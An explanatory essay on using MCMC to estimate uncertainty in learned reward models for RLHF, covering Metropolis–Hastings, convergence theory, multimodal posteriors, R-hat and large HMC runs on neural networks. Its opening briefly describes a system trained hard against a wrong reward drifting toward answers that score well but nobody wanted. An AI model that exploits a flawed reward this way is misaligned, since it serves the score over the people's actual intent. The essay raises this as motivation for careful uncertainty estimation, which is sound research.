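# What "MCMC makes no assumptions about the posterior's form" does and does not guarantee for learned reward models

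## Reward posteriors, MCMC and the claim that it assumes nothing

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores outcomes or answers and is fitted to human judgements. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model or a robot learns from people's preferences instead of a hand-written objective. Typically, a person picks the better of two options. Developers collect many of these choices, adjust the network until its scores agree with them, and then train a second system to produce outputs that score highly.

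*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that one comparison carries at most one bit of information. A realistic number of comparisons leaves many reward functions that fit the choices about equally well. Ordinary training returns just one of them, and if that one is wrong, a system trained hard against it can drift towards answers that score well but that nobody wanted. With an estimate of how uncertain the reward is, developers can penalise or discard answers with uncertain rewards, and they can choose their questions to learn more from each human answer. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for producing such estimates, traces both uses through the recent literature. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) had already proposed using a full distribution over rewards to act cautiously and to ask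 further questions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues more generally, in a case summarised by *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), that an advanced AI system should act as a decision-maker that is uncertain about human values, because treating its objective as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is one family of methods for measuring this uncertainty. It draws samples from a probability distribution by a random walk that visits regions in proportion to their probability. Its advocates recommend it because it makes no assumptions about the form of the distribution. That is true of the algorithm, with a qualification about running time, but it is easy to misread as a claim that the resulting uncertainty estimate is free of assumptions, which is false.

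### The posterior over reward functions

Write θ for the parameters of the network and r_θ for the reward function they produce. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over parameters that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. A common choice gives every weight its own normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood is the probability of the observed human choices given a reward function. For comparisons the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

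P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_θ(A) − r_θ(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The coefficient β expresses how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. If two options have equal reward, people pick each with probability 0.5. With β = 1, they pick the better option with probability 0.73 when the reward gap is 1, and 0.88 when it is 2.

If the answers are independent once the reward function is given, their probabilities multiply. Let D be the data and let A_i be the option that the person chose over B_i in the i-th comparison. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions after the data:

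p(θ|D) = p(θ) ∏ σ(β(r_θ(A_i) − r_θ(B_i))) / p(D).

The numerator is easy. For any particular θ, a computer runs the network on each pair, multiplies the resulting probabilities and multiplies again by the prior. The denominator p(D) is the integral of that numerator over every possible θ, and it makes the total probability equal to one. Most of the reward networks in Zhou and Biyik's experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards. The connections between those two layers alone number 4,096, so the integral runs over more than four thousand dimensions. Nobody can compute it directly. Dropping it leaves the form in which the posterior usually appears:

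p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ σ(β(r_θ(A_i) − r_θ(B_i))).

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, built a small posterior of this kind. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated car trajectories. During this stage the reward was a weighted sum of four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collision. The prior was uniform over the permitted weights, and the likelihood was the sigmoid above with no separate β, which is equivalent to β = 1. After every answer, a variant of MCMC drew new samples of the weights. The program then picked two samples that were probable and far apart, computed the best trajectory under each, and showed the driver those two trajectories as the next pair.

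Zhou and Biyik choose questions by a more exact criterion, expected information gain, which depends on how the posterior is spread over reward functions. A method that misestimates this spread will lead to the wrong questions. Suppose half of the sampled reward functions give option A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which is one bit of uncertainty about the answer, but each sample alone leaves only 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits of information about which reward function is right. If every sample instead gives 0.5, the average prediction is the same, but the answer yields no information because all the uncertainty is in the person's choice and none is in the reward.

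### One Metropolis–Hastings step

The oldest MCMC algorithm in general use, Metropolis–Hastings, comes from Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues in 1953 and W. K. Hastings in 1970. *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015) introduces it for any target density "computable up to a multiplying constant". Here the target π(θ) is the posterior. One step from the current parameters θ goes as follows.

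1. Propose new parameters θ′ from a distribution q(θ′|θ), for instance by adding a small random number to each weight.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, min(1, π(θ′)q(θ|θ′) / π(θ)q(θ′|θ)).
3. With that probability, move to θ′. Otherwise stay at θ and record it once more.

The factors of q correct for proposals that favour one direction over the other. If the perturbation is symmetric they are equal and drop out. The unknown constant drops out whatever the proposal. Write f(θ) for prior times likelihood, so that π(θ) = f(θ)/p(D). Then

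π(θ′)/π(θ) = [f(θ′)/p(D)] / [f(θ)/p(D)] = f(θ′)/f(θ).

p(D) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so it cancels and the algorithm never needs its value. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) also concludes that the target enters the acceptance probability only as a ratio.

Suppose the only unknown is θ, the reward gap between options A and B. Let its prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let β be 1, and suppose that four out of five answers favour A. Up to a constant, the posterior density is f(θ) = exp(−θ²/2) σ(θ)⁴ σ(−θ), which is 0.031 at θ = 0, 0.047 at θ = 1 and 0.0097 at θ = 2. If the chain is at 0 and a symmetric proposal distribution yields 1, the density ratio is about 1.5, so the chain always moves. If it is at 1 and the proposal is 2, the ratio is 0.21, so the chain moves to this less probable value about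 one time in five and otherwise records 1 again.

The acceptance rule ensures that, once the chain's position follows the posterior, moves from any θ to any θ′ are as frequent as moves back. The next step therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, which means the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution. Under certain conditions on the chain, averages over the run converge to the posterior's averages as the run gets longer. This property is called asymptotic exactness.

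None of these steps requires the density to be bell-shaped, single-peaked or symmetric. Robert's demonstration uses a normal density multiplied by sin²(x) and sin²(2x), which cuts it into separate humps with zero density between them. With proposals up to 1 unit away, a histogram of 10,000 steps reproduces the humps. The sampler's code contains the formula for the density but no description of its shape. "No assumptions about the form" is correct in the sense that whoever runs the algorithm must be able to evaluate the density up to a constant but need not know its shape in advance.

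### Methods that fix a form in advance

The claim that MCMC makes no assumptions about the posterior's form contrasts it with methods that fix that form in advance, such as the Laplace approximation. This method finds a peak of the posterior by ordinary training, then places a Gaussian there whose width depends on how sharply the density curves at the peak. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for a language-model reward, restricting the calculation to a final scoring layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen network. The result is a Gaussian whatever the true posterior looks like. Ober (2022) notes in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* that it therefore cannot have heavy tails or several peaks, though the true posterior may have both.

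Variational inference chooses a family of distributions, often one independent Gaussian per weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior by a standard measure of divergence. A richer family allows a better fit, but its best member can still match the posterior poorly, and more computing time cannot produce a result outside the family.

Deep ensembles are the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ*. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and use the disagreement between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik used five networks, the usual number. An ensemble does not force the posterior to be Gaussian, but Ober states that adding networks without limit does not in general recover the true posterior.

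An experiment in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a fixed form can distort a reward posterior. It infers rewards from demonstrations of behaviour, using a likelihood closely related to Bradley–Terry in which an expert favours more valuable actions exponentially. The test world is a grid of nine cells with a goal worth 10 and a hazard worth −30, and the data are 50 steps by an expert who avoids the hazard. MCMC samples showed a strongly skewed posterior for the hazard's reward. AVRIL, a variational method, returned a symmetric normal curve because it can represent only normal distributions. Some of its curves were also far narrower, which made the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard look extremely unlikely. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this second error to AVRIL's use of a single best estimate of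 the values of actions, where MCMC keeps a distribution over them, so the normal shape does not explain the whole gap. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports using MCMC in its experiments after a variational method gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing what to ask.

People accept a fixed form mainly because it takes less computation. On standard control problems, the sampler of Bajgar and colleagues took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. Zhou and Biyik's method, which maintains a Gaussian over 200 directions in parameter space, ran more than 40 times faster than MCMC on a network's last layer. Because MCMC is slow, much of the work that applies it to rewards keeps θ small. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) could use 200,000 steps per run because its reward was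 a weighted sum of features from an already trained network, and only the weights varied. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes MCMC as mainly a tool for small models and a reference for checking approximations.

### Two readings of the claim

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) dispute that verdict in *Position*. They argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as ordinary training and should become the standard for Bayesian neural networks, citing runs on networks with tens of millions of parameters. They also state the claim in its current form, that sampling avoids reliance on "simplifying distributional assumptions". Bajgar and colleagues call their sampler "agnostic to the shape of the posterior". Salimans, Kingma and Welling (2015) made an earlier version of the claim in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo and Variational Inference*,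 describing MCMC as "nonparametric and asymptotically exact".

All three phrases compare ways of approximating a posterior that someone has already specified. Read that way, the claim means that MCMC adds no restriction of its own to the posterior's shape. This holds in the limit of infinitely many steps but can fail badly before then. When Robert shortened the proposals in the example above from 1 unit to 0.1, the chain explored only one of the humps in 10,000 steps. It moved on more than 9,000 of those steps, so the high acceptance rate did not indicate that it had missed the rest of the posterior. Salimans and colleagues concede that in practice nobody knows how many steps are enough, and Sommer and Rügamer concede that for large networks no one can guarantee convergence on a realistic budget.

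Uncertainty obtained by MCMC rests on assumptions however many steps the chain runs, so the other reading, that it assumes nothing, is false. At every step, the algorithm computes an acceptance probability from a density that it must be able to evaluate. For a reward model, that density is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, both of which are formulas that a modeller wrote down. In the example with five answers, the proposed move from θ = 1 to θ = 2 has an acceptance probability of 0.21 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 0.79 when it is 3. With the wider prior, the chain will spend much more of its time at large reward gaps and the reported uncertainty will be wider, although the answers and the algorithm are the same.

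Bajgar and colleagues compared their algorithm with an older MCMC method and found no significant difference for any of the nine rewards, which is good evidence that both sampled the same posterior. But both runs used the same normal prior, with a standard deviation of 10, and the same model of the expert. The agreement therefore does not show that the prior is good, since two correct samplers would agree even if it were bad.

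Because p(D) cancels, Metropolis–Hastings does not compute it. This constant is the probability that the prior and likelihood together assigned to the observed answers, and statisticians use it to compare sets of modelling assumptions. Ober counts the lack of a straightforward way to compare models among the main drawbacks of MCMC.

When Zhou and Biyik trained on labels from a crowd of annotators, none of their methods predicted held-out choices well. They attribute this to preferences with several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. But their comparison methods included last-layer MCMC, which does not have this limit, so leaving the posterior's shape unrestricted was probably not enough. A likelihood that assumes one reward function for everyone has to treat disagreement between people as noise, whichever method explores the posterior.

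None of these researchers hides the assumptions. Bajgar and colleagues state their prior and their model of the expert, and Sommer and Rügamer defend the standard normal prior at some length. The second reading arises when the phrase travels without the rest of the paper, and a reader takes a 95% credible interval (a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) for something that the data alone produced. Between the human answers and that interval lie several layers:

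- the prior over the network's weights;
- the network and its features, which determine the reward functions it can represent;
- the Bradley–Terry model as an account of how people choose;
- the value of β, and any temperature that rescales the posterior as a whole;
- the sampling run, including its convergence, its length and whether each step used all of the data.

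## What the convergence theorem promises

Asymptotic exactness rests on the ergodic theorem for Markov chains. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, state it in a form that covers continuous parameters such as the weights of a reward network. Write π for the posterior, P(θ, A) for the probability that a chain at θ moves into the region A in one step, and Pⁿ(θ, A) for the probability that it is in A after n steps. The theorem has three conditions:

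- The posterior π is the chain's stationary distribution.
- The chain is irreducible: from any starting point, it can eventually reach every region that has positive posterior probability.
- The chain is aperiodic: it does not cycle through separate regions in a fixed order.

If all three hold, then for almost every starting point θ,

Pⁿ(θ, A) → π(A) as n → ∞, for every region A,

and, with probability one,

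(h(θ₁) + … + h(θ_N)) / N → E_π[h] as N → ∞,

for any quantity h whose posterior average exists. For a reward model, h might be the reward gap between two answers. It might also equal 1 when answer A outscores answer B and 0 otherwise, and then its average is the posterior probability that A is better. Averages of this second kind also determine credible intervals, so those converge too.

None of the convergence theorem's conditions concerns the shape of the posterior π, so to that extent it is proven that MCMC makes no assumptions about the posterior's form.

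### What each condition rules out

Metropolis–Hastings meets the first condition by construction, provided that prior times likelihood has a finite integral, so that there is a posterior to sample.

In an example from Roberts and Rosenthal, a chain with three states is not irreducible. From state 1 or 2 it moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 3 it never moves. The uniform distribution is stationary, but a chain that starts in state 1 never visits state 3, so its averages converge to the wrong values. The same would happen when sampling a reward posterior if the prior ruled out all values between −1 and 1 for some weight and no proposal changed that weight by more than 1. In Robert's example with the humps, the density is zero only at isolated points, so even the chain with short proposals can eventually jump across them, and the theorem applies.

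A chain that always moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1 is periodic. It leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, but if it starts in state 1, the distribution of its position never converges to uniform, because the chain is certain to be back in state 1 at every third step. Its long-run averages are still correct, and Roberts and Rosenthal show that this holds for periodic chains in general. They add that MCMC algorithms are rarely periodic.

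The theorem promises convergence from "almost every starting point", which allows a chain to fail from starting points that together have zero posterior probability. For example, a chain might have positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, with all the posterior probability on position 1, which the chain never leaves. From any other position x, it jumps to 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise moves to x + 1. If it starts at 2, it has a one in two chance of climbing forever. Metropolis–Hastings avoids this problem if the posterior density is finite everywhere and the proposal density is positive and continuous everywhere, as it is when the program adds normal noise to every weight. The chain is then irreducible and aperiodic, and it converges from every starting point.

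The conditions are therefore easy to satisfy, but a chain that satisfies them may still be far too slow to use. Roberts and Rosenthal point out that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Deriving a rate requires a further assumption, for example that the chain's distributions after one step, from all possible starting points, share a common component of size ε. Then after n steps the probability of any region is wrong by at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 459 steps. With ε = 10⁻²⁰, the same guarantee takes about 5 × 10²⁰ steps, although the ergodic theorem applies to both chains.

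### How many independent draws a run is worth

Successive states of a chain resemble each other, so N steps carry less information than N independent draws. Let ρ_k be the correlation between values of h that are k steps apart. The autocorrelation time is τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), and for a chain that mixes,

standard error ≈ posterior standard deviation × √(τ / N).

The ratio N/τ is the effective sample size. A run of 10,000 draws with an autocorrelation time of 500 is as informative as about 20 independent draws, and its error is 22% of the posterior standard deviation. In *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer describes a chain where each value has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before. Its autocorrelation time is 199, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent draws. Reducing the error to 1% of the standard deviation would take about two million steps.

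Many questions need much less precision than that. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, fitted a model of an influenza outbreak at a boarding school and estimated how long pupils took to recover. With 4,000 draws, the median was 1.85 days. With 40 draws, equivalent to about 20 independent ones, five repeated runs gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86 days, a difference with no medical importance. An effective sample size of 100 reduces the error to a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, and reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000.

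The square-root formula has conditions of its own. According to *A Short Review of Ergodicity and Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021), it holds for sufficiently well-behaved quantities if the chain is geometrically ergodic, meaning its distance from the posterior shrinks exponentially. Brown, Rosenthal and Zhou (2026), in *Markov Chain CLTs*, settled the converse question for reversible chains, which include Metropolis–Hastings chains. If h has a finite posterior variance, the formula holds exactly when N times the variance of the average tends to a finite limit. Some chains that stay in one place for too long don't meet this condition, and their averages still converge, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

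Nobody knows τ in advance. Users estimate it from the run, so the estimate reflects only the regions the run has visited.

### Two rewards that explain the same choices

Suppose that in every comparison so far, the better-sourced answer was also the longer one. A reward for good sourcing and a reward for length then explain the choices equally well. Let θ be the reward of a short, well-sourced answer minus the reward of a long, unsourced one. Let its posterior be an equal mixture of N(m, 1), for the sourcing reward, and N(−m, 1), for the length reward.

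At θ = 0, midway between the modes, both components have density exp(−m²/2)/√(2π). At a peak, nearly all the density comes from one component, which has weight one half. The density at the midpoint is therefore about 2·exp(−m²/2) times the density at a peak.

A random walk with steps of at most 0.5 must land within 0.5 of the midpoint between the two modes to cross from one to the other. In the long run, the chain visits that strip in proportion to the strip's probability, which limits how often it can cross.

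This limit also applies to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), even though HMC uses gradients to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, proved a bound which implies that, for this posterior, one HMC step crosses the midpoint with probability at most T·exp(−m²/2)/√(2π), where T is the length of the simulated trajectory. The last column below assumes T = 1, which corresponds to the usual tuning.

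| m | Density midway, relative to a peak | Share of draws within 0.5 of the midpoint | Average stay on one side under HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.6% | at least 226 steps |
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 in a million | at least 670,000 steps |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 1 in 10²¹ | at least 10²² steps |

All three chains are asymptotically exact. With m = 3, the bound implies an autocorrelation time of at least 225 for the question of which reward is right. Ten thousand HMC steps are then equivalent to at most about 44 independent draws, which is enough to show that both rewards are plausible. With m = 5, a run of that length will usually visit only one mode. With m = 10, at a billion steps per second, the average stay on one side would last about 400,000 years.

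A chain that starts near +10 gives a 95% credible interval of 8.0 to 12.0, when the correct interval is −11.6 to 11.6. It also gives a probability of 1 that the short, well-sourced answer is better, when the correct probability is 0.5. The error also affects the choice of questions. Asking a person to compare these two answers would yield almost a full bit of information about which reward is right, but the estimate from samples of one mode is close to zero, so a program that relied on those samples would have no basis for choosing this question.

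The problem doesn't show in the run's output, because the chain moves freely within its mode and the estimated autocorrelation time is short. Geyer calls this pseudo-convergence, and reports that people working on complicated problems have seen samplers appear to converge and then, after weeks of running, find a new region that radically changed the answer. A chain that never leaves one mode can still estimate some quantities well, such as the absolute value of the gap, which averages 10 in both modes. Margossian and Gelman therefore recommend checking the effective sample size separately for every quantity of interest.

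A sampler's failure to move between modes does no harm when the modes represent the same function. *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Tan, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about decision trees, where different tree structures can produce identical predictions. Different weights in a neural network can also represent the same function. The two modes in the example represent different functions, because their rewards rank some answers in opposite orders.

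### Modes that hold little probability

Even independent draws from the exact posterior can miss a mode. If a mode holds 1% of the posterior probability, 100 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A chain whose draws are equivalent to 20 independent ones misses it about 82% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once requires 299 independent draws.

This matters most when the rare mode contains the bad outcome. Suppose an action has reward 1 under 99% of the posterior and −1,000 under the remaining 1%. Its expected reward is about −9. In 37% of runs with 100 independent draws, every draw is 1, so the estimate is 1. The correct standard error is about 10, but the program estimates it from those identical draws and returns zero.

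### What theory says about speed

Mathematicians have proved useful bounds on mixing time for some classes of posterior. The most tractable class is the log-concave densities, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so they cannot have separate peaks. A reward posterior is log-concave if the prior is normal, the likelihood is Bradley–Terry and the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the log posterior is then a sum of concave functions of the weights. This argument no longer applies if a network computes the reward and all its weights vary, and the posterior can then have separate peaks.

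HMC has a large advantage over a random walk on well-behaved posteriors. Mangoubi and colleagues cite results in which HMC's running time grows as the fourth root of the number of parameters, while a random walk's grows in direct proportion. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10,000 then multiplies the running time by 10 for HMC and by 10,000 for the random walk. This advantage disappears when the posterior has separated modes. For the equal mixture above, Mangoubi and colleagues show that both methods, tuned in the usual way, slow down at the same exponential rate, exp(−m²/2), because the gradient inside one mode contains no information about the other. Longer trajectories do not help, because the computation they require grows at least as fast as the chance of crossing between modes.

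More data can make a sampler mix more slowly. The width of a mode typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If new comparisons keep fitting both rewards equally well, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the width of each mode but leaves the distance between the modes unchanged. In the units of the example, m goes from 5 to 10. Tan and colleagues proved a milder version of this effect for Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that sums many small decision trees. When the true function has at least as many additive parts as the model has trees, their slightly simplified sampler takes time to reach the best-fitting region that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of data points. In simulations with the standard sampler, mixing also got worse as the data grew.

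Proving that a particular chain has run for long enough is a separate problem. In *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Hobert and Jones note that a rigorous answer requires a detailed study of that chain, so most applications go without one. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* whether a general-purpose test could replace such a study. Their test takes the program that runs the chain, a time t and a correct upper bound on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish chains that are close to their stationary distribution by time t from chains that are still far from it at some multiple of t.

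Even this lenient problem is hard. For a given starting point, it is at least as hard as every problem in a class called statistical zero knowledge, and researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of those. For the worst starting point, it is coNP-hard, which is stronger evidence that no fast test exists. Without any restriction on the mixing time, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a fast test that works for every chain, but they don't rule out proofs about particular chains, such as those with log-concave targets.

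### What tempering and parallel chains can add

Defenders of MCMC reply that nobody has to rely on a single chain with small steps. Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each on the posterior density raised to a power 1/T, where T is the posterior temperature. Higher temperatures flatten the density. With m = 10 and T = 25, the density midway between the modes rises from 4 × 10⁻²² to 0.14 of the peak, so the hot chain crosses easily. The algorithm proposes swapping states between chains and accepts swaps by a rule that keeps the true posterior stationary for the chain at T = 1. It keeps only that chain's draws, so the method remains asymptotically exact. Tan and colleagues study a simpler remedy, a single chain at a raised temperature, which mixes faster but samples a flatter distribution than the posterior.

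Parallel tempering works if the hottest chain finds every important mode and neighbouring temperatures are close enough for exchanges to succeed. The hottest chain can miss a mode when modes differ in width. For example, if two well-separated normal modes in ten dimensions have equal probability but one is ten times narrower in every direction, the narrow mode's share falls from one half to about 3 in ten billion at T = 25, so the hot chain will practically never find it. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) also warn in *The MCMC convergence graph* that sophisticated samplers, including parallel tempering, can leave well-separated modes unexplored.

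Running independent chains from different starting points can reveal modes that a single chain would miss. If each chain in the two-mode example is equally likely to start on either side, four chains all land on the same side one time in eight and agree on the wrong answer. More modes require more chains. Gu and colleagues calculate that if n chains fall at random into M equally likely modes, on average n(1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹ of them end up alone in a mode. With ten modes, that average is 2.7 for 20 chains and 0.3 for 50. A lone chain could be the only evidence of a real mode or a failed run. Geyer objects that users who know nothing about the posterior cannot ensure that a chain starts in every region, and that agreement between chains may then give them false confidence.

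Finding the modes also doesn't establish how much probability each one holds. If one mode holds 99% of the probability and another 1%, and half of the chains start near each and never cross, the pooled samples will be split evenly between the two. Adding chains reduces random error, but as Margossian and Gelman point out, it does not remove the bias from the starting points. Each chain still has to run long enough to lose that bias.

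The difficulty largely goes away once the modes have been located. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) places a Gaussian on each mode, weights each by its estimated probability, and uses the mixture to generate Metropolis–Hastings proposals. Under the paper's assumptions, this sampler gets faster as the posterior becomes more concentrated, and in the limit its draws are nearly independent. The acceptance step corrects for the error in the Gaussian shapes, so the method remains asymptotically exact. Its speed depends on a complete list of the modes, which the sampler does not find itself.

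## Finite runs on neural-network posteriors

No sampler can work from a complete list of modes when the model is a neural network, because there are too many. In a hidden layer of 64 units, exchanging two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different parameter vector that computes the same function. There are 64! ways to order the units, or about 10⁸⁹. A network with two such layers, like most of those in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, has about 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent versions of every setting of its weights. With an activation function such as tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the count by 2⁶⁴ for each layer.

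### Copies of one function, and different functions

The usual prior gives all the weights in a layer the same independent normal distribution, so reordering the units does not change the prior density. It does not change the likelihood either, because the network still computes the same function. Every mode therefore has a huge number of exact copies with the same posterior probability.

Missing some of these copies does not affect quantities that depend only on the function, such as the reward gap between two answers, because those quantities have the same distribution in every copy. Averages of the weights can depend on which copies are included. Over the full posterior, every unit in a layer fills each role equally often, so corresponding weights all have the same average, and a network built from those averages would be useless.

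Other modes represent different functions, like the rewards for sourcing and for length in the earlier example. In practice, both kinds of mode look the same during a run, because in either case the chains settle in different places and stay there.

### R-hat

The standard check on a finite run is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It requires several chains from different starting points and a quantity h to monitor. Let there be M chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance of h within a chain, and V the variance of the M chain averages. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, use this form:

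S = W(N − 1)/N + V

R-hat = (M + 1)/M × S/W − (N − 1)/(MN)

For long chains, R-hat is close to 1 + (M + 1)/M × V/W. If all the chains cover the same distribution, their averages converge, V shrinks towards zero and R-hat approaches 1. Users commonly accept values below 1.1, though some require values below 1.05 or 1.01. Many programs report the square root of S/W instead, so the same threshold is stricter in some programs than in others.

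When four chains sample the two-mode posterior with peaks at 5 and −5 and a standard deviation of 1 around each, R-hat is about 43 if two chains are in each mode, which is a clear warning. If all four are in the same mode, R-hat is about 1. V and W are both computed from the draws, so a region that no chain has visited affects neither, however much probability it holds. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own run, most of the posterior might lie in regions the method cannot discover.

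R-hat can also be high when nothing important is wrong. Gu and colleagues fitted a model of how an anaesthetic drug moves between a central compartment of the body and two peripheral ones. Swapping the two peripheral compartments leaves the predicted drug concentrations unchanged. Eight chains split three to five between the two labellings. R-hat ranged from 8 to 18 for the four exchange rates but was 1.002 for the drug's elimination rate. In another experiment, they fitted a single straight line to data that came half from one line and half from another. R-hat for the slope was 26, and this time the two groups of chains gave different predictions. A high R-hat alone does not distinguish these cases, so users have to compute it for the quantities they care about.

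For a reward model, those quantities are reward gaps. Individual weights are a poor choice because of the copies. Raw scores are too, because adding a constant to every reward leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons provide no information about the constant.

### The 2021 reference run

Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the posterior of realistic networks as accurately as possible, however much computation that took. They ran HMC on a 20-layer network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and on a text network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They first made the image network's posterior smooth and well defined by replacing batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it, and by using a smooth activation function. They also left out the random alterations of training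 images that developers normally use, because these have no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

Each HMC step used the full training set of 40,960 images, spread evenly over 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The trajectory length was π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. On a spherical normal distribution, a trajectory of that length replaces the current position with the random momentum, so the next draw is independent of the last. The posterior is not a spherical normal distribution, but most weights turned out to have a posterior spread close to their prior spread, which supports the choice. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, one trajectory took 70,248 steps, and one draw took about an hour.

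The researchers ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. This took more than 60 million passes through the data. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 passes, so the run used as much computation as training about 120,000 networks. On the film reviews, each draw took 24,836 steps, and they kept 400 draws from each of three chains.

In function space, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set and about 98% of those on the IMDB test set. In weight space, R-hat was also small for most weights, but for some it was so large that the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions.

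The high values in weight space could come from copies of the same function, from different functions, or from both. The low values are weaker evidence of mixing than they appear. If the data hardly constrain a weight, its posterior is nearly the same as its prior in every mode, so chains in different modes will sample nearly the same distribution for it.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that HMC mixes surprisingly well in function space. They consider it extremely unlikely that a chain jumps between isolated modes. Instead, they attribute the mixing to large connected regions of the posterior, where a long trajectory can reach functions that make diverse predictions. This explanation is supported by their finding that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. If each chain had been confined to a narrow set of functions, adding chains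 should have helped much more.

Chains can still disagree substantially when R-hat is below 1.1. For three chains of 240 draws, R-hat stays below 1.1 as long as the standard deviation of the chain averages is less than about 28% of the standard deviation within a chain. Suppose that h is 1 when answer A outscores answer B and 0 otherwise, and that the three chains estimate its average at 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63. R-hat is then 1.09, so the run passes by the usual rule, even though B scores higher more often in one chain and A does in another. R-hat stays low because h varies so much within each chain that the difference of 0.26 between the highest and lowest averages is small by comparison. Class probabilities can also vary widely within a chain. Izmailov and colleagues show test images for which a single chain alternates between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and one near 0.

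### The same samples on unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues released their draws, and Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used them in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* to measure how often the three CIFAR-10 chains agree. They averaged the predictions within each chain and found that all three chains favoured the same class for 90% of images in the ordinary test set. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with distortions such as noise and blur, agreement fell below 60% for some distortions.

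Finite chains disagree somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by resampling the first chain's 240 draws with replacement. These artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of images for every type of distortion considered. Sampling error therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between the real chains, and the researchers conclude that no single chain explores the full range of the posterior's predictions.

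Resampling treats the 240 draws as independent. If successive draws in the original chain are correlated, the resampled chains agree too often, and some of the gap comes from chains moving slowly through a region they would all eventually cover. A longer run would fix slow movement, but it might not help chains that are stuck in separate regions. Either way, 240 draws from one chain misrepresent the posterior's predictions on distorted images.

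Izmailov and colleagues had reported higher agreement between chains. One chain agreed with the pooled predictions of the other two on 94% of ordinary test images and 86% of distorted ones. They averaged over all distortions and compared one chain with a pool, whereas Sharma and colleagues required all three chains to agree and looked at each distortion separately. In both studies, agreement fell as images became less like the training data. The training data constrain a plausible network's outputs fairly tightly on similar images but much less on other images, so chains in different regions of the posterior disagree more on those.

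### Why this matters more for rewards than for image labels

Training a system against a reward model moves the system's answers away from those that people compared. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore a normal result of using a reward model, whereas an image classifier may encounter distorted images by accident. The reward model's uncertainty estimate has to be accurate on the kind of input where Sharma and colleagues found that the chains agreed least.

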